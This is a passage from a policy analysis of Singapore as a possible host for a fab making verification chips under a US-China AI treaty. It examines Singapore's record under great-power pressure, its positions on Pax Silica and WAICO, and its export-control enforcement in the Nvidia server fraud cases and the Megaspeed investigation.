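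In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles from a commercial ship carrying them home from an exercise in Taiwan. China's foreign ministry protested and demanded that Singapore keep to the one-China principle, which in Beijing's view excludes military contact with Taiwan. Singapore replied that the vehicles were state property and therefore immune from seizure. Hong Kong returned them after two months, and a court there later fined the shipping company for lacking a permit. Beijing also reportedly left Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong off the guest list for its Belt and Road summit in May 2017. It received him on an official visit that September, although Singapore had not given up training in Taiwan.

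The seizure started an argument in Singapore. Kishore Mahbubani, a former ambassador to the UN, wrote in 2017 that small states must behave like small states and that Singapore should have been more restrained about the South China Sea. Bilahari Kausikan, once the foreign ministry's top civil servant, called this muddled and dangerous, and the law minister sided with him. Most governments would want their host to share Kausikan's view and resist pressure from other states, but not when they are applying the pressure themselves.

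The episode is also a practical warning for treaty chips. China could act without entering Singapore because the vehicles stopped at a port it controlled. Chips should travel directly to their destination, preferably by air, and never change ships in the territory of a party that is not supposed to handle them.

Between 2018 and 2020, Washington asked governments around the world to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. Singapore never announced a ban. Its regulator set security and resilience requirements and let the operators choose their suppliers. In June 2020 Singtel chose Ericsson for one of the two nationwide networks, and StarHub and M1 chose Nokia for the other. Huawei got a smaller role with TPG, a minor operator. The responsible minister said that Singapore had not explicitly excluded any supplier. Washington got most of what it wanted, Beijing had no decision to protest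 against, and neither visibly penalized Singapore.

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Singapore restricted dealings with several Russian banks and banned exports to Russia of military goods and of controlled electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. Russia had vetoed action by the UN Security Council, and this was the first time in more than 40 years that Singapore had imposed sanctions without the Council's authority. No other ASEAN member did the same. Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries, which did Singapore little harm because the two countries don't trade much.

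Singapore said it imposed sanctions for its own reasons, because a small state cannot accept that a large neighbour may simply invade. Western governments wanted other countries to join their sanctions, but there is no public evidence that they had to press Singapore. This is therefore not a clear case of outside pressure, though it is probably the case most relevant to a chip plant.

| Episode | Demand | Cost to Singapore | Outcome | About technology? |
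|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay, 1994 | US: do not cane him | Cool relations; US opposition to hosting a trade meeting | Caning went ahead, with two strokes fewer | No |
| South China Sea and Taiwan, 2016 | China: stay out of the dispute; end military contact with Taiwan | Nine vehicles held for two months; a diplomatic snub | Training continued; vehicles returned | No |
| Huawei, 2018–2020 | US: keep Huawei out of 5G | None visible | No ban, but the main networks used other suppliers | Yes |
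| Russia, 2022 | No public demand on Singapore | Place on Russia's list of unfriendly countries | Financial sanctions and export bans | Yes, in part |

Singapore openly refused a great power over Fay, which concerned its criminal law, and over Taiwan, which concerned the training of its army. Any government would defend these matters as its own business, and neither involved technology that the other side could withhold. In the two cases that do involve technology, Singapore ended up close to the American position, openly over Russia and without saying so over Huawei. Singapore is not known to have refused any serious public demand from Washington about technology.

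This doesn't prove that Singapore would give in over treaty chips. It may have had good reasons of its own to prefer Ericsson and Nokia, and to punish an invasion. But the government could not leave the decision to phone companies, as it did with Huawei, because its customs officers would have to either release a shipment of treaty chips or hold it.

If China attacked Taiwan, or the United States attacked another country, Singapore might want to ban electronics exports to the attacker on principle, as it did with Russia in 2022. A ban worded like that one could easily cover treaty chips, because they contain cryptographic circuits. The treaty parties would presumably still want to monitor each other's AI during such a crisis, so the host agreement would have to exempt treaty chips from Singapore's own sanctions.

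### The Pax Silica declaration

On 12 December 2025 Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration at a summit in Washington. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to MDDI (2025). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in early discussions but did not sign.

The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, so it does not oblige Singapore to refuse anything to China. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, quotes its main passages. The signatories want to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. They will encourage partnerships across "strategic stacks" of the supply chain, which range from minerals and energy to semiconductors and the most advanced AI models. Singapore sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong,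 to sign, and he spoke about harnessing AI for the public good rather than about any rival.

Washington is more open about the purpose. The State Department calls Pax Silica its flagship effort on AI and supply-chain security. Simanjuntak notes that it aims to "reduce coercive dependencies", which strongly implies coercion by China. India joined in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. By June, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, but Singapore and the Philippines were still the only two from Southeast Asia.

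Ruben Durante, an economist in Singapore, told Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, that the country is the kind of "trusted node" the United States wants in its AI supply chains, with strong governance, ports and data centres. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor there, thought Singapore would benefit from a place in Washington's discussions of joint chip ventures and from some protection against shortages.

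The protection has so far been disappointing. Simanjuntak reports that in June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models without warning, then reversed the decision. The licensing rule of November 2026 covered Singapore despite its signature. Kevin Chen, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026) that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone over high-end chips, even when this hurts its partners.

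### The invitation from Beijing

China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Five of the signatories are ASEAN members: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, explains that WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation created by treaty and headquartered in Shanghai. Joining it is therefore a bigger step than signing Pax Silica.

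Washington has considered making countries choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’* (2026) carries a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, including the Pax Silica members. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. It does not mention China, but Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both, had alarmed officials in Washington. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send it. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would stifle progress in AI and benefit nobody.

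Singapore confirmed on 9 September that it had received an invitation to WAICO. MDDI told parliament that ASEAN had no common position on either body, and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision since.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks joining the China-led WAICO would give Singapore more say over AI standards, provided that the organization does substantive work and operates independently, according to Yam News's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026). Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy adds that Singapore could obtain technology it cannot develop itself and depend less on the United States. Other analysts warn that joining could limit Singapore's dealings with US-aligned partners and bring American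 technology sanctions. Gomez says Singapore has faced this dilemma before, since it has to put its own strategic interests first while staying friendly with both China and the United States.

At the UN on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. A UN convention would suit Singapore well because the country could work on AI rules with both powers without joining a group led by either. Hosting a treaty fab would serve the same interest, although Balakrishnan did not propose it.

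### Even-handed, or leaning to Washington?

Singapore's government would describe all this as dealing with each question on its merits. It holds a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. MDDI says that its minister, Josephine Teo, sits on a UN agency's AI commission with members from both countries. Singapore has signed a non-binding declaration and is considering an invitation to join an organisation. It is prudent to take longer over the invitation, because joining would bring more obligations than signing the declaration did.

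Simanjuntak accepts much of this. She reads the signature on Pax Silica as a hedge that requires little of Singapore, whose economic ties lean towards China and whose security ties lean towards America. On that view, signing an American declaration offsets trade with China, and Singapore's overall position is more balanced than any one part of it. This is the pattern one would expect from Kuik's definition.

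The case that Singapore tilts toward Washington rests on technology, not trade. Singapore was a founding signatory of the American initiative. Five of its neighbours joined the Chinese initiative when it was founded, but Singapore did not. Its main 5G networks use European equipment. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that, after the November rule, Singapore's ministries said they were in touch with American officials and exploring the "trusted access" that Teo wants. They are asking for a place inside the American system, which gives the government a reason not to annoy the people who grant it.

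Companies face similar pressure. Okun and Viterale (2026) argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that firms in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and Chinese technology ecosystems, and that this is getting harder.

But the November rule can also support the opposite conclusion. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all helped to found WAICO, and Washington put Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, under the same licence requirement as them. If Singapore has been favouring Washington to protect its access to chips, it has gained little. Beijing might find this reassuring, and Singapore might conclude that joining WAICO would do it less harm than it feared. Singapore has also been willing to criticise American officials publicly, as when its home affairs ministry complained that American investigators gave little help with an inquiry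 into servers.

Chinese officials have been friendly in public. Xi met Wong in Shenzhen on 20 November 2026, four days after Washington announced the new rule. Xi said the two countries should be "sincere friends who trust each other" (People's Daily, *Xi says China, Singapore should strengthen strategic communication, enhance coordination*, 2026). Wong said the friendship had deepened despite a more complex world (Yew, *PM Wong, Xi reaffirm close Singapore-China ties amid growing global tensions*, 2026). The news agency EFE reported the same day that Singapore wanted closer cooperation with China on AI (ABC Color, *Singapur busca reforzar cooperación en IA con China*, 2026).

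Such warmth is weak evidence, since Chinese state media describe most friendly visits in similar terms. Chinese scholars are often more sceptical. They commonly call Singapore's policy *daguo pingheng*, or great-power balancing, and many think its purpose is to keep the United States in the region as a counterweight to China. A common Chinese saying holds that Southeast Asia relies on China for its economy and on America for its security. A Chinese negotiator who thinks this way would place Singapore somewhere between a neutral country and an American ally like Japan.

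The evidence suggests that Singapore tilts moderately towards Washington in advanced technology. The tilt is shallow, consisting of a non-binding declaration, some commercial decisions about telephone equipment and requests for access to American chips. China has tolerated Singapore's much deeper military ties with the United States since 1990 and still holds exercises with Singapore's forces. Beijing could therefore probably accept Singapore as a host, but would want stronger guarantees against American interference than Washington would want against Chinese interference.

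Singapore's decision on whether to join WAICO will be the best new evidence of its independence from Washington. If it joined and accepted the American reaction, it would be openly defying a known American preference about technology for the first time. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because Singapore could have many reasons to stay out of a new organisation in Shanghai. Beijing would notice whether the refusal came before or after a letter from Washington.

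## Judging how Singapore enforces export controls

A host must apply the treaty's rules equally to every party, and the best evidence of how Singapore would do this is how it enforces export controls. Since early 2025, its police have been investigating companies that bought American servers, probably containing Nvidia processors, and sent them to Malaysia. American officials suspect that many such processors end up in China. The investigations have not yet led to a verdict, but they show a lot about what Singapore will and won't do for a foreign government.

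### What Singapore's export law covers

The main statute is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 1 January 2003. It covers military goods, dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and anything that could help to make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them (Singapore Statutes Online, *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, 2002). Besides exports, it regulates transhipment (moving goods between ships or aircraft in Singapore), transit (passing through on the same ship or aircraft), the electronic transfer of technology, and brokering (arranging a deal between other people), according to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*.

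Singapore borrows most of its list of controlled goods. *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls* (2024), a presentation for exporters, traces the list to a European Union list and the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Singapore is not a member of the group, so it follows these lists by choice. A "catch-all" clause extends the controls to unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they will be used for weapons of mass destruction. Fewer goods need a permit when they only pass through Singapore, although it added 37 product categories to each of the transhipment and transit lists in 2019, according to Singapore Customs' *Singapore’s Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020).

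An exporter applies for a permit at least five working days before loading. Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* lists the documents to attach, where applicable: a statement from the end user, and either an export licence from the country that supplied the goods or confirmation that the country sets no conditions on re-exporting them. The application also names the country of final destination and the companies that will receive and use the goods, according to Singapore Customs (2022). Frequent exporters can get one permit for many shipments if they screen their customers, keep records and run audits, as Singapore Customs' *Bulk Permit* explains.

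Singapore enforces export controls mostly by checking documents. An officer can reject an end-user statement that looks implausible, but has no power to inspect a warehouse in Malaysia to see whether the goods are there.

A treaty chip that only signs records would probably fall under the usual exemption for authentication, so it would need no permit and nobody would have to file an end-user statement for it. Singapore could require both by adding treaty chips to its own control list. The five working days' notice would be short compared with the months it takes to make a shipment.

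### Why Singapore does not enforce American controls

Singapore enforces UN Security Council sanctions because the UN Charter obliges it to. Since November 2017 it has banned all commercial trade with North Korea, including goods that pass through its port. In 2019 a Singapore court jailed a trader, Ng Kheng Wah, for nearly three years on charges that included supplying luxury goods to North Korea. Controls agreed in multilateral groups enter Singapore's law through the control lists it borrows.

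The American limits on AI processors are unilateral. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But he expected companies to take account of any that applied to their business, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. So Singapore's customs officers have no duty to stop a server bound for China merely because the United States forbids the sale.

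Ministers have said little about why Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls, beyond saying that it has no obligation to, but two other reasons seem likely. China now has its own export controls that apply abroad, and if Singapore enforced the US controls, it could expect China to ask it to enforce China's too. Singapore would also lose some trade if it enforced the controls of every country that uses its port.

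Singapore could change this policy, however. Malaysia addressed the American concern in its own law in July 2025, when it began to require a permit for anyone exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips. Singapore could do the same. In 2022 it banned electronics exports to Russia without waiting for the UN. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that existing laws were probably adequate, but he did not rule out changing them later, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

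### How a lie to a supplier becomes fraud

Singapore's prosecutors have found another way to reach people who evade American export controls, by charging them with defrauding the supplier. An American server maker such as Dell risks heavy penalties if its products go to a forbidden customer, so it asks a buyer in Singapore who will use them. If the buyer says it will use them itself, knowing this is untrue, it has tricked Dell into a sale Dell would otherwise have refused. That can be fraud under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code.

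That offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Prosecutors have to prove that the accused made the statement, that it was false, and that the intent was dishonest, but not that anyone broke American law or that any processors reached China.

Shanmugam first told reporters that companies might have defrauded Singapore's own agencies by giving false destinations on customs documents. The fraud charges reported since then instead concern lies to suppliers. A separate investigation into Megaspeed concerns suspected false declarations about servers.

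Prosecuting these sales as fraud leaves gaps. A buyer who tells the truth commits no fraud, even if the sale breaks American law, and fraud is hard to prove if the supplier already knew the truth. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, another server maker. They accuse the three of routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia (Garekar 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Super Micro itself faces no charges in the United States, and nothing public connects those sales with the ones in Singapore's courts. But a defence lawyer in Singapore could reasonably ask how much Super Micro's sales staff relied on what their customers told them.

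The charges also depend on American policy, because suppliers would have little reason to ask about end users if they had no export controls to obey. Singapore correctly says that it does not enforce American export controls, but its fraud law gives them some indirect force.

### The Nvidia server cases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, and American politicians wanted to know where its chips had come from. Some of them named Singapore in a letter that urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. Singapore's authorities had meanwhile received an anonymous tip about servers. Shanmugam said the tip did not come from any government and the United States had made no request about it.

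Police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, according to Reuters. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. They were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the group's head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

Shanmugam said Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He could not say how many servers there were or whether they stayed in Malaysia, and he could not confirm that they contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors filed additional charges on 6 March, and at a hearing a week later they said the alleged offences involved more than $390 million, Chambers reports. About $250 million of that concerned Wei and Woon's dealings with Dell and Super Micro in 2024.

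Prosecutors charged no one else until April 2026, more than a year later, when they charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with fraud. On 1 July they announced charges against three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, and more charges against the four people already charged. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) sets out the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out.

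Police also took control of about S$56 million in assets. About S$55 million of this is a house, which an order now forbids the owner to sell, and the rest was in bank accounts. Prosecutors allege that Wei paid for the house with more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports the police's reasoning that the servers are the proceeds of a crime if Aperia obtained them by fraud, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe they were. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. Prosecutors can use this approach against a buyer who never spoke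 to the American supplier, but they must still show that Aperia committed the fraud.

Lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies said in July that their clients deny the charges and will contest all of them. They described the transactions as ordinary commercial deals that had to comply with several countries' rules at once, and asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux". Washington repeatedly revised its chip rules in those years, which might excuse a misunderstanding about which sales were legal but does not explain a false statement about who would use a server. The defence may have a stronger argument about the meaning of "end user". A cloud company that owns servers and rents out their computing power could honestly describe itself as the user, even if its customers are abroad, but that would be harder to claim for servers it had sold.

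Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies. By early December 2026 there was no report of a verdict against any of them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, is a much bigger case. Bloomberg estimates that it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*), more than ten times the sum that prosecutors gave for the first server cases.

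BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about servers. The fullest account of the Singapore investigation is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry said that for the first four months of its investigation, Singapore did not know the Americans were interested in the same company.

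Agents from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 for a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then Megaspeed's chief executive, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport to stop her from leaving the country.

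The two governments describe that day differently. The American departments call the visit an enforcement action that BIS carried out "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement. The ministry calls it a voluntary check and treats the police interview as part of Singapore's separate investigation. Both descriptions could be true, though each suits the government that gave it. Neither government published what the check found.

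The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. To prove that a declaration was false, the police had to establish where the servers went after Malaysia, which required records from other countries. They also wanted information about Super Micro, which had supplied servers but gave them little help. On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's public prosecutor, asked American officials to secure the company's cooperation. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry said that by November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance".

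In February 2026 the police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, links this to the limited information from the United States and other countries. However, the police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, a formal caution rather than a conviction, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They returned her passport after eight months, and she left the same day.

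The investigation continues into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began.

The case became a diplomatic problem in autumn 2026, when the press reported that American officials suspected Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the accusation groundless, and Singapore said it had never investigated her for espionage. The ministry published its account, including the complaint about American help, on 12 November. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, was in Washington that day and the next, and agreed with Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, to keep talking about Megaspeed. Garekar reports that when The Straits Times asked about the complaint, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not answer, and the Justice Department pointed to its arrests in March. The joint American statement of 16 November did not address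 the complaint either.

On 16 November, BIS announced the licensing rule that covers Singapore. The next day, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for trusted access to American technology.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata and five other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One of the five, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips but did not find that a diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American controls, and it has hired an American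 law firm to review its compliance.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American suppliers' servers went through Singapore to Malaysia | Singapore's investigators say so |
| The servers contained Nvidia chips under American control | Singapore thinks it likely |
| Aperia executives lied to suppliers about the end user | Charged; Wei and the companies deny it; no verdict |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial received proceeds of that fraud | Charged; no verdict |
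| The servers in the Singapore charges went on to China | Unproven, and the charges do not depend on it |
| Huang committed an offence over Megaspeed's declarations | Police found insufficient evidence |
| Huang gave police inaccurate information | Police judgement, which no court has tested |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under investigation in the United States; no charges |

### The American criticism and Singapore's reply

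Senator Tom Cotton made the case against Megaspeed in an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, which drew on a press investigation (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). The letter described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, executives who mostly lived in China, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Cotton did not criticise Singapore's government, and he noted that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down.

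A harsher critic could use the same facts against Singapore. A company with hardly any visible staff used a Singapore registration to buy billions of dollars' worth of the world's most sensitive chips. The police have investigated it for 21 months and charged nobody. They let its former chief executive leave and never made the other suspects come in. BIS evidently drew a similar, more general conclusion when it said publicly that Singapore presents a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

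Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, began his reply by saying that Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips are in use there, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest are billed to companies in Singapore but shipped directly to other countries. These figures are good evidence against the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's output disappears in Singapore, but they do little to address the Megaspeed investigation, because the servers in that case did pass through the country.

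Singapore's better argument is that the missing evidence was abroad. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying in Canberra on 24 November, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." The US Justice Department may have had a decent reason to withhold evidence, because it was preparing its own case against people at Super Micro and prosecutors seldom share evidence before an arrest. But if the US withheld the evidence, it has little basis for criticising Singapore's failure to prosecute.

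Singapore's enforcement was slow, but American enforcement was no faster and was more political. Some of the loudest American complaints were about American officials. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Senator Pete Ricketts asking why Megaspeed's listing took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for the same delay. House Democrats asked for records on whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Reuters also found that the US government had put off listing more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid trouble with China.

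Singapore's reply is weakest on the law. It repeatedly and correctly says that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Malaysia's permit rule shows that a neighbour in much the same position could write its own. With such a rule, Singapore's police might have been able to charge someone for shipping without a permit, regardless of what information the United States shared.

By 1 December the dispute had eased. The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation. Officials say such things during negotiations, and the licensing rule is still in force. The praise may also have pleased Beijing less than it pleased Singapore.

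### Speed and standards of proof

Singapore's authorities acted quickly when they had a suspect within reach. They charged three men the day after the raids, and took Huang's passport the day they interviewed her. Almost everything else was slow. The alleged lies to suppliers began about 15 months before the raids, and as far as anyone has disclosed, an anonymous informant uncovered them rather than routine customs checks. The first companies came to court 16 months after the raids.

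Complicated fraud cases take years in most countries, so slow prosecution is not a weakness particular to Singapore. But a treaty supervisor who suspects tampering with a batch of chips cannot wait for a criminal court. The supervisor must be able to lock up the batch within hours and decide what to do with it within weeks.

The cases also involve very different standards of proof. A Singapore prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS only has to find a significant risk. BIS blacklisted a company, while Singapore released the former chief executive of much the same company. Singapore's judges can demand strong proof even when the UN requires the sanctions. In 2017 the High Court overturned part of the case against Chinpo Shipping, a local company that had paid a Panama Canal fee for a North Korean ship later found with Cuban arms on board, because prosecutors had not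 shown that the payment could contribute to North Korea's nuclear programme.

A treaty party's view of this depends on whether it expects to make accusations or face them. If Washington claimed that a Chinese agent had corrupted the plant, Beijing would want the host to ask for proof, while Washington would want the suspected engineer removed the same day. Singapore's treatment of Huang suggests that it could partly satisfy both. It held her passport for eight months and banned her from returning, although it had not convicted her of anything. A government with such powers can keep a suspect away from a treaty fab while it looks for evidence. It could also misuse them, and a party whose engineers kept losing their permits on weak grounds would have little chance to challenge the decisions in court.

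### Seeing beyond the border

Shanmugam said in 2025, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," and the Megaspeed case supported this. Singapore had the company's registration and declarations, and its chief executive was in the country for a time. But the purchase records were in the United States, and the servers were somewhere beyond Malaysia. The part of the case about Huang failed when the other governments sent little information.

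A treaty would not automatically fix this. Evidence of interference with the plant would most likely come from the treaty parties' intelligence services, which guard their methods even more closely than the FBI guards a pending case. If the FBI would not help a friendly police force with a case involving a server company, Singapore should not count on the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security to explain how they know that an engineer took a bribe.

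### Independence from Washington

Singapore did not simply take orders from the United States in these cases. By its own account, it started both investigations without an American request, and the American statement does not contradict this. It declined to prosecute Huang, although prosecuting him would have pleased many people in Washington. It then publicly complained about the FBI while its digital minister was asking the Americans for access to chips.

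The timing reflects less well on Singapore. The raids came a few weeks after American politicians singled out Singapore, and the charges against Shi came one day after the ministry's statement, while the world's press was asking about Nvidia servers. There may be innocent explanations, such as the tip that preceded the raids or an investigation that happened to be ready. Still, American attention may influence how fast Singapore moves, even if it does not decide how a case ends.

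The offer Lawrence Wong repeated in November matters more for a treaty fab. He said Singapore will not enforce American controls but is working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". So far that has meant visits made with the company's consent, like the one to Megaspeed. A treaty fab would be full of American machines, and BIS can also ask to check how foreign buyers use those. American agents could therefore have a lawful reason to ask to see inside the plant, separate from the treaty's inspections. Chinese inspectors would have no equivalent, and Beijing would surely raise this before agreeing to Singapore as host.

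### Treatment of Chinese nationals and firms

Singapore charged Li, a Chinese national, and two Singaporeans with the same offence. It released Huang for lack of evidence, though Washington thought she might be a spy. It has announced no action against Alibaba's subsidiary, which the United States blacklisted. None of this suggests that Singapore singles out Chinese people or companies, which could give Beijing some reassurance.

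Successful fraud prosecutions nevertheless serve American policy, even if the police treat everyone they arrest fairly, because the alleged victims are mostly American companies and the alleged lies concern American rules. Shanmugam said that Singapore's refusal to let firms exploit their connection with it "applies to all our trading partners". A test of that claim would be a case in which someone in Singapore lied to a Chinese supplier, for example to get restricted gallium for an American weapons maker. The same section of the Penal Code should apply, but there is no known prosecution of that kind, so Beijing can only rely on the minister's statement for now.

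### Why resold servers are only a partial guide

The server trade is about as hard to police as any. The goods come from abroad, belong to private companies and move on within days, and the people who handle them can make a lot of money by hiding where they go. A treaty fab would be easier to police because it makes its own chips on a fenced site, where inspectors count the wafers. Each chip also holds a key that identifies it. When a shipment reaches Beijing or Virginia, inspectors there can have every chip sign a test message and check the results against the plant's list. Singapore would not have to trace anything through Malaysia, because the inspectors at the destination would notice if a chip were missing.

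Smugglers would also have little interest in treaty chips. Unlike a stolen Nvidia processor, which can train a model, a stolen treaty chip is mainly useful to someone who wants to study it for weaknesses. The bigger danger is that somebody alters chips before they leave the plant, and the server cases provide no evidence about that.

Parliament could also make breaches of the treaty a crime under Singapore's own law, so police would not need to build a fraud case around what a buyer told Dell. Singapore's chemical industry is a closer comparison than its server trade, because Singapore lets international inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The national office that deals with them is part of Singapore Customs. But those inspections are routine, and no great power has much to gain from corrupting them.

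Of the lessons from export control enforcement, those about police work apply best to making verification chips. Suppose inspectors find that an engineer changed a dopant dose and that an unexplained payment reached his brother's bank account in a third country. Singapore could arrest the engineer that day and hold his passport for months. But to find out who made the payment, it would have to ask another government for help, as it asked Washington about Super Micro, and that government might be the one behind the payment.

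## Estimating whether Singapore would resist pressure

A government that wanted to stop production of treaty chips could threaten Singapore to make it halt the work. Whether that would succeed depends on how badly the government could hurt Singapore by carrying out the threat and how much Singapore would lose by giving in.

### Exposure to each power

Singapore trades about S$2.5 trillion in goods and services a year, of which S$1.4 trillion is goods, according to the trade ministry's parliamentary answer, *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of 12.5% tariff on Singapore's economy*. The total is roughly three times Singapore's gross domestic product (GDP) of about S$800 billion. This ratio somewhat overstates how exposed Singapore is to trade pressure, because many of the goods only pass through its port and earn it a margin. Even so, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected Singapore to take "a bigger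 hit than others" from a trade war, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM Lawrence Wong on the Implications of the US Tariffs (Apr 2025)*.

China accounts for about 13 per cent of Singapore's goods trade and the United States for about 10 per cent, but the United States trades more services with Singapore and has invested far more there. About a fifth of the foreign direct investment in Singapore is American. Only a few per cent comes from mainland China, though some Chinese money arrives through Hong Kong. Singapore's companies have invested more in China than in any other country, and Chinese regulators could interfere with those investments.

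About 6,600 American companies have offices in Singapore, according to *US leaves door open to lower Singapore tariff deal* (Subhani, 2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, put the number at about 6,000 in *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (AsiaOne, 2026). These companies give Washington influence, since Singapore would suffer if they left. But they would complain loudly if Washington damaged Singapore.

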